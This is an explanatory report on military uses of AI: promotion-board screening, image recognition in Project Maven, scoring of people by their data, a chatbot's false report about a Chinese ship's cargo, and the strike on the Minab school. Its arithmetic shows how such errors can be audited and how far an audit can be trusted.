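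Their simplest method splits the reports into terms and notes which ones appear in each officer's record. A linear model then gives each term a positive or negative weight, and an officer's score is the sum of the weights for the terms in the record. The weights are chosen so that the scores best reproduce past decisions. A phrase ranking an officer first among twelve captains might raise the score a lot, while faint praise might lower it.

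These simple models predicted decisions about as well as deep learning, and experienced raters recognised the phrases that mattered most. Air Force raters use such a restricted vocabulary that a list of key terms captures much of what boards respond to. But predicting boards' decisions doesn't show that the officers who received the right phrases went on to do better work.

RAND also proposed using the models to highlight the strongest and weakest statements in a record. A board member can check a highlighted statement against the original report, which is harder to do with a single score. But a busy member may read only the highlights.

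### Enlisted boards and the Air Force's tests

In October 2025 the Army announced a plan to screen enlisted records before promotion boards meet. Major General Hope Rampy, who led Army Human Resources Command, said boards had to score thousands of records, some from soldiers with no real chance of promotion. The Army is starting with a pilot for noncommissioned officers and needs further authority from Congress to extend the screening to officer promotions.

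Reports differ on what the software does. MeriTalk describes a "naive" system that checks for prerequisites such as schooling or command experience, which is mostly a matter of applying rules. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* reports that the Army's algorithm also scores evaluation reports, which amounts to predicting merit.

The Air Force disclosed its own tests in May 2026. Its senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, said the service was "not letting AI pick" officers, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). He said the software automated background work so that people could understand the records more easily. But software that determines what a board member reads first, or which facts appear in a summary, can influence the vote. MyBaseGuide reports that the tests cover enlisted and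 officer boards and the Air Force Personnel Center had issued no formal statement about them.

### Hidden names and human override

Army officials say that their tool ignores names, branches and ranks. Promotion boards already work without officers' photographs and marital status, which the Army began removing from their files in 2020. But a model can infer hidden information from the rest of the text, as it can with résumés. The 2023 model didn't use branch as an input either, yet in one year the algorithm left military intelligence officers off the invitation list because their evaluations were worded differently. Staff had to add more than 30 officers by hand.

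Hiding the branch may have contributed to that error. Raters of intelligence officers use different words for the same praise. A model can learn this if it is given each officer's branch, but otherwise it may treat the unfamiliar wording as a sign of weaker performance.

The developers left race and gender out of the training data so that they could use that information to check for bias afterwards. DefenseScoop doesn't report what they found, but it quotes Colonel Kristin Saling, who directed the project, as saying that women and minorities tended to have weaker files than white men. She thought this might be partly because more of the white men served in prestigious branches such as infantry and armour, but the Army had not yet studied the question.

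Officials also say that people can override the software at every step. Staff have done so at least at the invitation stage, when they added the intelligence officers. Rampy said the algorithm had improved with retraining, and MeriTalk reports that it wrongly excludes fewer than five officers a year. That figure includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so it could fall because the algorithm improved or because reviewers came to trust it and stopped looking for mistakes.

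Independent checks would help distinguish these explanations, but the Pentagon has few people to do them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

### What a model learns from past boards

Labels are the answers attached to a model's training examples. In promotion tools, the label is usually a past board's decision or a score that a person gave to a report. The model can therefore learn the preferences behind past decisions, as Amazon's hiring tool did.

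Promotion boards may select candidates from some groups at higher rates than others. In the results Stitt gave Congress, boards promoted 21% of white candidates and 10% of Hispanic candidates for colonel in operations specialties. These figures alone don't show that the boards were unfair, but a model that imitated them perfectly would reproduce the gap whatever its cause.

Forced rankings can also make strong officers look weaker than they are. Suppose ten excellent officers work for the same senior rater, who can give a top rating to only half of them. The officer rated sixth might easily have come first in a weaker unit, but the model receives only the lower rating. An opinion article by Captain Nathaniel Fairbank at the Modern War Institute argues that this has harmed the Army's AI Scholars, who study at leading universities and then compete with one another for top ratings. Boards promoted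 four of the first seven to major on time, compared with more than 80% of captains normally. The explanation is plausible, but seven people are too few to prove it. Even if each had an 80% chance of promotion on time, there would be about a 15% chance that four or fewer were promoted.

The Command Assessment Program, which used interviews, tests and feedback from peers and subordinates, produced better evidence that files are a poor guide to command. Stitt reported that it found 168 lieutenant colonels and colonels not ready for command because of harmful leadership behaviour, and that the old system, which used only evaluation reports, would have selected them. A model trained on that system's choices would have learned to treat files like theirs as good. Task & Purpose describes the opposite case, an officer who ranked last of 30 on the file and first in the assessment. Both examples come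 from leaders who supported the programme. The Army cancelled it in 2025 and went back to choosing commanders from their files.

### The people nobody observes

Better labels would record how well people did in the higher post, but the Army has such records only for people it promoted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If a tool screens out 3,000 soldiers, its developers can't count how many of them would have done well as master sergeants, even if a study finds that everyone the tool advanced performed excellently.

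The tool's decisions may also affect the later careers of the people it rejects. A sergeant it ranks low can miss out on a military school or a demanding assignment and so have a weaker file for the next board, which makes the original low score look correct a year later.

Research that predicts selection also cannot show how rejected applicants would have performed as officers. For example, Campion, Campion and colleagues analysed the written parts of applications to the US Air Force's Officer Training School, in samples totalling 1,828 people, to see whether text could improve predictions and narrow racial gaps in scores. The outcome they predicted was selection into the school.

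An armed force could send some randomly chosen officers from below the cutoff to an independent assessment, just as an employer can interview a few low scorers. Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) describes tests of planning and decision-making, starting in 2027, for colonels and Navy captains who are eligible for promotion. The tests will give the Pentagon a similar opportunity, because officers whom the boards pass over will have results too. However, a simulated battle is only a substitute for performance as a general, and the Pentagon has not decided how much the test will count.

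### Auditing the rejected files

A check that takes less work is to reread a random sample of the rejected files, as suggested for résumés. This shows whether the software removed people the board would have wanted, but not whether the board's preferences are sound.

Suppose the software screens out 3,000 of 10,000 records, and the board would have selected 1% of those 3,000, or 30 people. Auditors reread 300 of the rejected files, chosen at random. On average they will have three of the 30 in their sample, but they may have none. The chance of that is roughly:

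0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

About one audit in twenty would therefore find nothing, even though 30 people had wrongly lost their chance. The table shows how the result changes with sample size, assuming 10 minutes per file. The last column gives the approximate maximum number of people who could have been missed, at 95% confidence, if the audit finds none.

| Files reread | Missed people in the sample, on average | Chance of finding none | Reading time | People who could still be missing after a clean audit |
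|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 17 hours | 90 |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 50 hours | 30 |
| 600 | 6 | 0.2% | 100 hours | 15 |

The last column uses the rule that if auditors find no errors in n files, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Rereading all 3,000 files would take 500 hours, so auditing 300 takes a tenth of the time the software saved. But even if that audit finds no errors, there could still be about 30 wrongful rejections among the 3,000 files. A service that finds that unacceptable should audit more files.

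Auditors can also miss a pattern if they rely on a purely random sample. Suppose all 30 missed people belong to one branch with 150 rejected files. A sample of 300 will contain about 15 files from that branch, including about three from missed people, which the auditors could easily dismiss as bad luck. If they read 50 files from that branch, they will find about ten. They should therefore read a minimum number from each branch as well as a random sample of the whole. They should not read only the files just below the cutoff, because unfamiliar wording can push a strong file far below it.

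The readers should be experienced board members from several branches, not the people who built the software or approved its list. They need the original reports without the software's scores or summaries. If they know the software rejected every file in front of them, they may expect to find no strong candidates. Where the rules allow it, it is best to mix the 300 files, unmarked, into the board's normal pile. Members then compare them with the real competition, and whether a file is good enough depends on that comparison.

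The people who check an AI's rejections also make mistakes. Suppose a panel reads a random sample of 300 of the 3,000 rejected files, and three of the 300 were good enough to select. If the panel finds those three but also wrongly approves 2% of the other 297, it will report about six false errors along with the three real ones. A second panel should therefore read every file the first would have selected, and neither panel should know why it was given the files. Each confirmed error in the sample suggests about ten among all 3,000. The service should decide before the audit how many confirmed errors would require it to send all the rejected files to the selection board. It should do the audit early enough for the board to read those files before it votes.

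## Finding patterns in intelligence data

Intelligence analysts often have only fragments of information, whereas a promotion board has a file on every officer it considers. The people analysts study may also be trying to mislead them. As Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out, an AI system can have far more data than necessary on some subjects and too little on others, such as North Korea, where collecting intelligence remains difficult. Corrupted records and disinformation make the problem worse.

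Analysts use AI to recognise objects in images, score people by the data they leave behind, and combine written reports. Each task produces a different kind of error, so a check that works for one may be useless for another.

### Recognising objects in images

The Pentagon's Project Maven began with finding patterns in intelligence data. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, the journalist Katrina Manson says the colonel who first ran it wanted a project that could demonstrate the future of war, and chose computer vision.

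To build such software, developers collect thousands of images and have people draw a box around each object and add a label such as "truck" or "missile launcher". The software adjusts its internal settings until its boxes and labels match the ones people made. It then draws boxes on new images, gives each box a label and a confidence score, and shows the analyst those that score above a threshold.

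Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times reported. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

The 60% figure is an average, so it depends on how many of the test images were taken in bad conditions. If accuracy was 30% on those images and they made up a quarter of the test, accuracy on the rest must have been 70%. If they made up half, it must have been 90%. In either case, a unit working through a foggy winter, with bad conditions in four images out of five, could expect an accuracy of only about 40%.

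Software that is less accurate than people can still be useful when there are too many images for people to look at. If 100 missile launchers were scattered evenly across a large set of images, and the 2024 figures were the share of launchers found, analysts with time for only a tenth of the images would find about eight. If the software searched every image and the analysts checked its detections, they would find about 50, although they would also spend time on its false detections. But analysts with time for every image would find 84 by themselves, so they would miss 34 more launchers if they looked only where the software pointed.

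Accuracy falls in new conditions because the software learns whatever patterns separated the labels in its training images, including accidental ones. If most of the launchers were photographed from an angle in a sunny desert, the software may rely on the shadow beside the vehicle or the sand behind it. Both cues disappear in an overhead image of a snowy field, where a launcher may look much like any other long vehicle. Fog also blurs the edges that distinguish one vehicle from another.

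Enemies deliberately change the conditions in which AI has to work. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it would work better in a large offensive against targets in the open.

When the software becomes less accurate, its confidence doesn't always fall too, which makes the lower accuracy harder to manage. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Confident errors can happen because a confidence score often reflects only a comparison between the labels the software was trained on. An unfamiliar farm machine may look much more like a launcher than like a bus or a tank, and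 so get a high score for "launcher", and raising the confidence threshold won't remove errors like this.

A unit can check whether the software's confidence scores are reliable by counting how many detections at each level are correct. Of 100 detections marked 90%, about 90 should be correct. The test images should come from the unit's current area, season and sensor, and analysts should label them without seeing the software's answers. The unit should calculate accuracy separately for clear and poor visibility.

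To check a single detection, the analyst should open the original image and compare it with one from another day or another kind of sensor, such as radar, which works through cloud. The analyst also has to find out what the object is being used for, because software can correctly recognise a building without any information about who is inside. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) gives outdated data as the likely cause of the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

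A commander can't judge from the 2024 figures how well the current software works, since retraining may have improved it and a new theatre may have made it worse. Regular measurement would settle the question, but some projects may not have planned for it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office asked officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some for target recognition and surveillance, about their plans. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

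### Scoring people by their data

Software can also score people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Developers might train it on the phone contacts, movements and other records of known members, so that it finds people with similar records. These scores are harder to check than labels on photographs, because an analyst can look at a photograph to see whether it shows a truck but can't see from a phone record whether someone belongs to a group.

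A common error is to mistake contact for membership, since a fighter's brother, doctor and landlord may all phone him regularly. The software can also score the wrong person, for instance if a fighter gives his old phone to a cousin. If the developers trained it on examples of members that include people who never were, such as police officers or clerks working for a government that the group controls, it will give high scores to more people like them.

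The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying Hamas targets. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel in the early days of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions, despite evidence that it made errors up to 10% of the time. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as terrorists and says its information systems are only tools for analysts.

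A 10% error rate can mean several things. The table imagines 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 belong to an armed group.

| What "10% errors" could mean | Members flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the people flagged aren't members | 1,600 | 178 | 10% |
| The system flags 10% of the people who aren't members | 1,600 | 9,800 | 86% |
| The system misses 10% of the members | 1,800 | Unknown | Unknown |

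The difference between 178 and 9,800 comes from the low base rate. The figure for Lavender is probably the share of flagged people who weren't members, because someone checking a target list can count that. This share depends on how the checkers decided who was a member. If they used the same phone records as the software, they would tend to make the same mistakes and record them as correct answers. The share also depends on whether they counted a man who had left the group years earlier, or a civilian employee of its government, as a member.

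A larger sample also gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. Ten errors in 100 randomly chosen cases are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, while 100 errors in 1,000 narrow the range to about 8% to 12%. The estimate applies only to the threshold in use at the time.

Whether a 10% error rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people on the list. An agency might accept it for a list of people to investigate further. A list of 1,000 people to bomb would wrongly include 100, and reviewers who approve everything would remove none of them. The error rate also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people the system identified correctly.

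A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the software didn't use. Rereading the phone records behind a high score mostly repeats the software's work, but an intercepted conversation in which the man takes orders is new evidence. The reviewer should also confirm that the phone still belongs to him and look for an innocent explanation of his contacts. If he is a doctor, for example, several fighters may have called him only because they were ill. If there is no independent evidence, the score is a reason to collect some.

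### Combining reports with a language model

When an analyst asks a chatbot about a collection of reports, the system typically searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. The model may misread a passage, drop a word like "possibly", or join unrelated passages.

Suppose a ship's cargo list includes vacuum pumps. A technical document explains that uranium enrichment plants use such pumps, and an intercepted message mentions equipment arriving by sea. A language model might write that the ship is carrying pumps for a nuclear programme. All three sources are genuine, but none connects this ship's pumps to a nuclear programme, and food-packing factories use vacuum pumps too. An analyst who only checks that the cited documents exist will miss the error.

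In 2026 a chatbot's mistake about the cargo of a Chinese ship reportedly brought American forces close to boarding it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, a report had circulated across the US military that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

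Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* summarises CNN's account of how the error arose. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation.

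CNN relied on unnamed sources, and some parts of its story are better supported than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passages that show how many sources support some of the claims.

| Part of the story | Support |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those four |
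| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another unnamed source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN couldn't establish this |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unclear |

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN, according to Ynetnews. Keating says CNN's story doesn't make clear exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials discovered the error. Accounts differ on who sent the report. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes a letter in which three Democratic senators attribute it to Special Operations Command Pacific, while CNN's account, as Slashdot quotes it, mentions only a special operations command analyst.

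Knowing which chatbot the analyst used would help investigators, but it may not explain the mistake. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. A government chatbot may therefore be no better at identifying cargo, even if it protects secrets better.

### How a familiar format hides a weak source

The analyst's second use of AI, to put the chatbot's answer into the standard report format, may have done as much damage as the first. A cautious officer who saw the answer on a chatbot's screen would ask where it came from, but in the standard format it looks like a document that has been through the usual checks. Ynetnews notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. The format is normally good evidence of quality because an analyst who writes such a report has usually read the sources, but AI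 can produce the same format when nobody has read them.

Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion without checking it against the manifest. It is less apt for the officers who received the report, because CNN's account suggests they learned about the AI only when they investigated. If they thought they were reading a person's work, training them to distrust AI would have made little difference.

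Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis decisions at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI also increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. They worried that younger analysts might trust it too readily, but gave no measurements to support this impression.

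### When one error looks like several sources

Analysts normally gain confidence when separate sources agree. But if several reports repeat the same mistake, their agreement is false corroboration.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components, which is odds of 1 to 9. Reports of such a cargo are four times as likely to appear if the suspicion is true as if it is false. After n independent reports, the odds are:

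odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 4ⁿ

One report raises the chance from 10% to about 31%. Three independent reports raise it to about 88%, which a commander might consider enough to board the ship. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the chance is still about 31%.

The press coverage of the Chinese ship shows how easily such copies accumulate. Ynetnews, Hindustan Times and Slashdot all carried the story, and the three senators cited it when they demanded investigations. Two House members also cited it in a letter to President Trump, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. All five apparently relied on CNN's unnamed sources, though a reader could mistake them for separate confirmations. Gulf News notes that the material the senators released didn't independently establish the failures. Details can also change in the retelling. FedScoop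 refers to a misidentified ship, whereas CNN's sources said that the chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo.

Language models can create false corroboration faster than people can. If two agencies give the same model the same manifest and ask the same question, their matching answers mostly show that the model is consistent. A second model is a somewhat better check, but it may have learned from much of the same text and make the same mistake. Once a false report is in an intelligence database, a chatbot may also retrieve it to answer a later question and use it as evidence for a new report, which then appears to confirm the old one.

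### Checks before release

Provenance is the record of the sources and the human or machine steps that produced a statement. Officials told CNN that the US government has no single set of rules for verifying information from AI before using it in operations. The senators asked for standards strong enough to keep every AI-generated error out of finished intelligence. No check can guarantee that, but an analyst can make errors like the one about the ship much less likely.

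The analyst should start with the statements that the conclusion depends on. Tracing all thirty statements on a page to their sources would take five hours at ten minutes each, but the conclusion may depend on only three, which would take half an hour. For each of these, she should open the original document and read the passage around the quotation. A summary of the document isn't good enough, because the error may be in the summary. If she can't find the original, she should remove the statement or clearly mark it as unverified.

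She should then separate what the sources state from what she or the model has inferred. In the pump example, the manifest states that the ship is carrying the pumps, but the link to a nuclear programme is an inference. Writing this out makes the weak step easy to see, and she can then ask what else would explain the cargo. She should also show the manifest to a pump specialist without mentioning the chatbot's answer.

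If several reports support a conclusion, the analyst should trace each one to its origin and count the origins. Three reports that cite the same intercepted message count as one source. If a report doesn't name its source, she should ask the office that issued it, and not count it as independent until she gets an answer. She should do the same with older reports that AI helped to write. Krohley's *Anchoring Intelligence* (2025) repeats the familiar warning that military AI platforms are only as good as their inputs. Those inputs now include the output of other AI systems.

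The report should also state on its first page where AI contributed. "AI-assisted" is too vague, because it could mean that software corrected the spelling or identified the cargo. A useful note would read: "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest. No specialist has confirmed this." The analyst should keep the name and version of the tool, her questions, its answers and the documents it retrieved, so that someone else can reconstruct what happened. FedScoop reports that the US National Archives advises agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them for decisions.

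Finally, the issuing office needs a list of everyone who received the report and every later report that cites it. If the cargo turns out to be harmless, the office can then send a correction to all of them and remove the false claim from the databases that chatbots search.

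## Speeding targeting and planning on the battlefield

Armed forces use intelligence reports and images to decide what to attack, in what order and with which weapons. The US military does much of this work in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of the Pentagon's image-recognition project. Staff were using it in February 2026 when American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By most accounts, the military's records still listed the school as part of a naval base. The Pentagon has not publicly explained why nobody corrected them, and press accounts disagree about how much the software contributed.

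### What the Maven Smart System does

Before such software, analysts searched separate systems for intelligence and compared satellite photographs to build target lists. Planners then worked out how to attack each site, and lawyers and commanders reviewed the results. People still do much of this work. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and study images to list targets for possible future wars.

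Maven puts planning tools and data from surveillance, sensors, logistics and intelligence in one program and shows the results on a dashboard, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Before the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A large language model, Anthropic's Claude at the time, scanned and summarised documents. Planners can use Maven to compare ways of attacking a target, including the fuel and munitions each would need, and to match the target to a unit that is available and suitably armed.

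Each of these outputs can be wrong in a different way. Suppose the software lists 300 sites, ranks a missile depot first and proposes sending two aircraft to attack it. An officer can check that the aircraft have enough fuel and the right weapons, and the plan may be excellent. But that check would not reveal that the depot closed years ago and the building is now a clinic.

Supporters of the software say it saves a great deal of time, though they describe different parts of the work.

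| Who makes the claim | What the work used to take | What it takes now |
|---|---|---|
| Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East | Hours and sometimes days, for some processes | Seconds |
| Albergotti, on planning a strike in Maven | Hours or days | Minutes |
| Two unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Post | Weeks of battle planning | "Real-time operations" |

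None of them gives measured times for the same task done both ways. Cooper was talking about sifting through data, which software can plausibly do in seconds. People may not be able to verify the data that quickly, because a search retrieves an outdated record as fast as a correct one. Cooper also said that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when.

### Testing machine-made plans

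A course of action is an option that a staff presents to a commander, such as which unit should attack which target, when and by what route. The US Air Force compared people and software at this task in a 2025 series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, who direct aircraft during combat, worked on simulated problems with and without software from several teams of developers.

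After the second experiment, the Air Force reported that the software had produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated about 30 times as many options as people working alone, with a similar error rate. A general involved in the programme cautioned that the software's plans weren't necessarily completely viable. After the third, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically sound, compared with 48% of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes.

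These are the Air Force's own summaries of simulated problems. Comparing the best program with people in general also makes the software look better than comparing it with the best human team, which presumably did better than 48%.

A similar error rate is less reassuring when there are 30 times as many options. If one plan in ten is unworkable, a staff that writes ten plans will produce one unworkable plan, and software that writes 300 will produce 30. Reviewing all 300 for ten minutes each would take 50 hours, so the commander will look only at the few plans the software ranks highest. The quality of its ranking therefore matters more than the average quality of its plans. A better experiment would count how often commanders chose an unworkable plan with the software's help and without it.

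Albergotti wrote in March 2026 that language models couldn't yet suggest strategies, but that Palantir expected them to do more of the planning. At the time, the Pentagon was replacing Claude with rival models because of a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. A military staff that changes models would have to repeat any test of its plans, as an employer does with a screening tool.

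### How the school in Minab became a target

The school building once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. The Washington Post found that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school also had a website and years of online activity.

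American records continued to describe the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. But that tool had no link to the military's official database for developing targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The analyst's remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

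The database made such mistakes more likely. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Each target has an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person told The Washington Post that for this site, the agency was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency.

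Staff had at least one more chance to find the error shortly before the war. Target vetting, a check of the intelligence behind a proposed target, is optional under American doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether anyone started the vetting.

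Albergotti reports that people would normally review the targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours. If something seemed odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Reviewers who saw only the outdated record would have had little reason to ask for this comparison, and nobody has established that they asked for it.

In July CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged the age of the data, with alerts to verify old information again. According to CNN's account, commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian article on the same story, adds that the platform required a senior officer's approval to put a site on the strike list.

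CNN's sources also said that analysts updated mobile and more dangerous targets first and fixed sites last. That order makes sense for locating targets, since a missile launcher can move overnight. But a building's use can change completely over ten years, and analysts working in that order were least likely to notice that kind of change.

Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No one on the team examined the Minab site before the strike, according to the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, which cites Bloomberg.

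The missiles hit the school on 28 February, in the first hours of the war. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

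### Why nobody caught the error

Four explanations have appeared in public. Albergotti's sources blame the people who maintained the data. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence (summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). CNN's sources blame commanders who bypassed warnings. Palantir has said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

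Each explanation would leave different traces in the records.

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| People let the data go out of date | The site was on a target list before Maven, and staff using older tools approved similar sites |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old data | Staff skipped checks on sites that Maven hadn't flagged, and say they thought it would flag them |
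| Commanders bypassed warnings | The platform displayed an alert for this site, and a particular officer overrode it |
| Maven worked as intended | Checking the age of intelligence wasn't one of its functions, and it displayed the database entry correctly |

Outdated data is the best-supported explanation. Almost every account includes it, and commercial satellite images show how long the military had to notice the changes. But outdated data doesn't explain why the record had not been corrected by the time an officer approved the strike. Even if Albergotti's sources are right that people caused the original error, other people may have missed it because they trusted Maven.

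Palantir's statement is compatible with this too, because a product can do everything its makers promised while its users rely on it for something it wasn't designed to do. Staff who assume the data are current because nothing was flagged would be making the same mistake as the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets, which suggests that Maven couldn't do this well enough before.

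CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If staff relied on the software to warn them about old data and it did, the problem was that commanders ignored the warnings. That is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, though the sources attribute it to haste rather than distrust. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in one system and staff relied on another, or if analysts trusted Maven and their commanders overrode the alerts. A log of the alerts would settle this question, which the published accounts leave open.

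Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images would have revealed the school. That is true of software that makes such checks, but software that reads only the target database would have repeated the error. No published test shows which Maven would have done. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told The Washington Post that supplying accurate and current data is the biggest challenge.

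### Did AI choose the site?

Accounts also conflict on how the military used AI to find targets. The Washington Post reports that Maven identified targets for the American operation, and The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 of them on the first day with Claude's help. But Albergotti says the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and that the compound in Minab was probably on a list people had compiled over decades. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the compound hadn't already been on a list.

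But hundreds of sites were added to the target list in the weeks before the attack, and a person familiar with the planning didn't know whether the school was one of them. One of the Post's sources said officials had identified the school as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, but didn't know whether the missiles had missed it or officials had confused it with the school.

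The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school, but the reporting doesn't rule out AI influence either. Even if people put the site on the list in 2010, Maven may have ranked it high enough to be struck on the first morning. Without that ranking, somebody might have checked the site before any strike. Investigators would need to find out when the site first appeared on a list, who or what added it, and how its rank changed in the last weeks before the war.

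### The unpublished investigation

A preliminary inquiry found within two weeks that the United States was responsible. At that point investigators didn't fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. A general from outside the command then led a full investigation and submitted his report in April, and Central Command has held it since.

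A standard intelligence review could have answered some of these questions, but the military hadn't ordered one by early July, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Analysts usually carry out this review after an important strike, examining all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. An American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review, but other sources said that the two could have gone ahead together. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran couldn't learn from them.

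In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. The answer would help explain what happened to the 2019 remark. If analysts had no procedure for sending a correction to the target database, the same thing may have happened to remarks about other sites.

In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed the causes of the strike. Congress may force the Pentagon to hand over the report, as both chambers' draft defence bills contain provisions to obtain it. Democrats, who will control both houses next year,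 have signalled that they will investigate the conduct of the war, according to International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

For now, the claim that staff relied too much on AI comes from unnamed officials describing a document that the public can't read. Some of them were involved in the investigation, which makes the claim worth taking seriously. But officials at Central Command have an interest in blaming the software, just as Palantir has an interest in blaming the data.

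### One target every 86 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds. It is tempting to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to review each target. But that figure is only the average interval between targets. Many people can review different targets at the same time, and they can start days or years before the first missile. The average review time is:

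minutes per target = (number of reviewers × minutes each one works) ÷ number of targets

The number of reviewers isn't public, so the table uses invented figures.

| Reviewers | Hours each works before the strikes | Average review for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 20 | 24 minutes |
| 100 | 20 | 2 hours |

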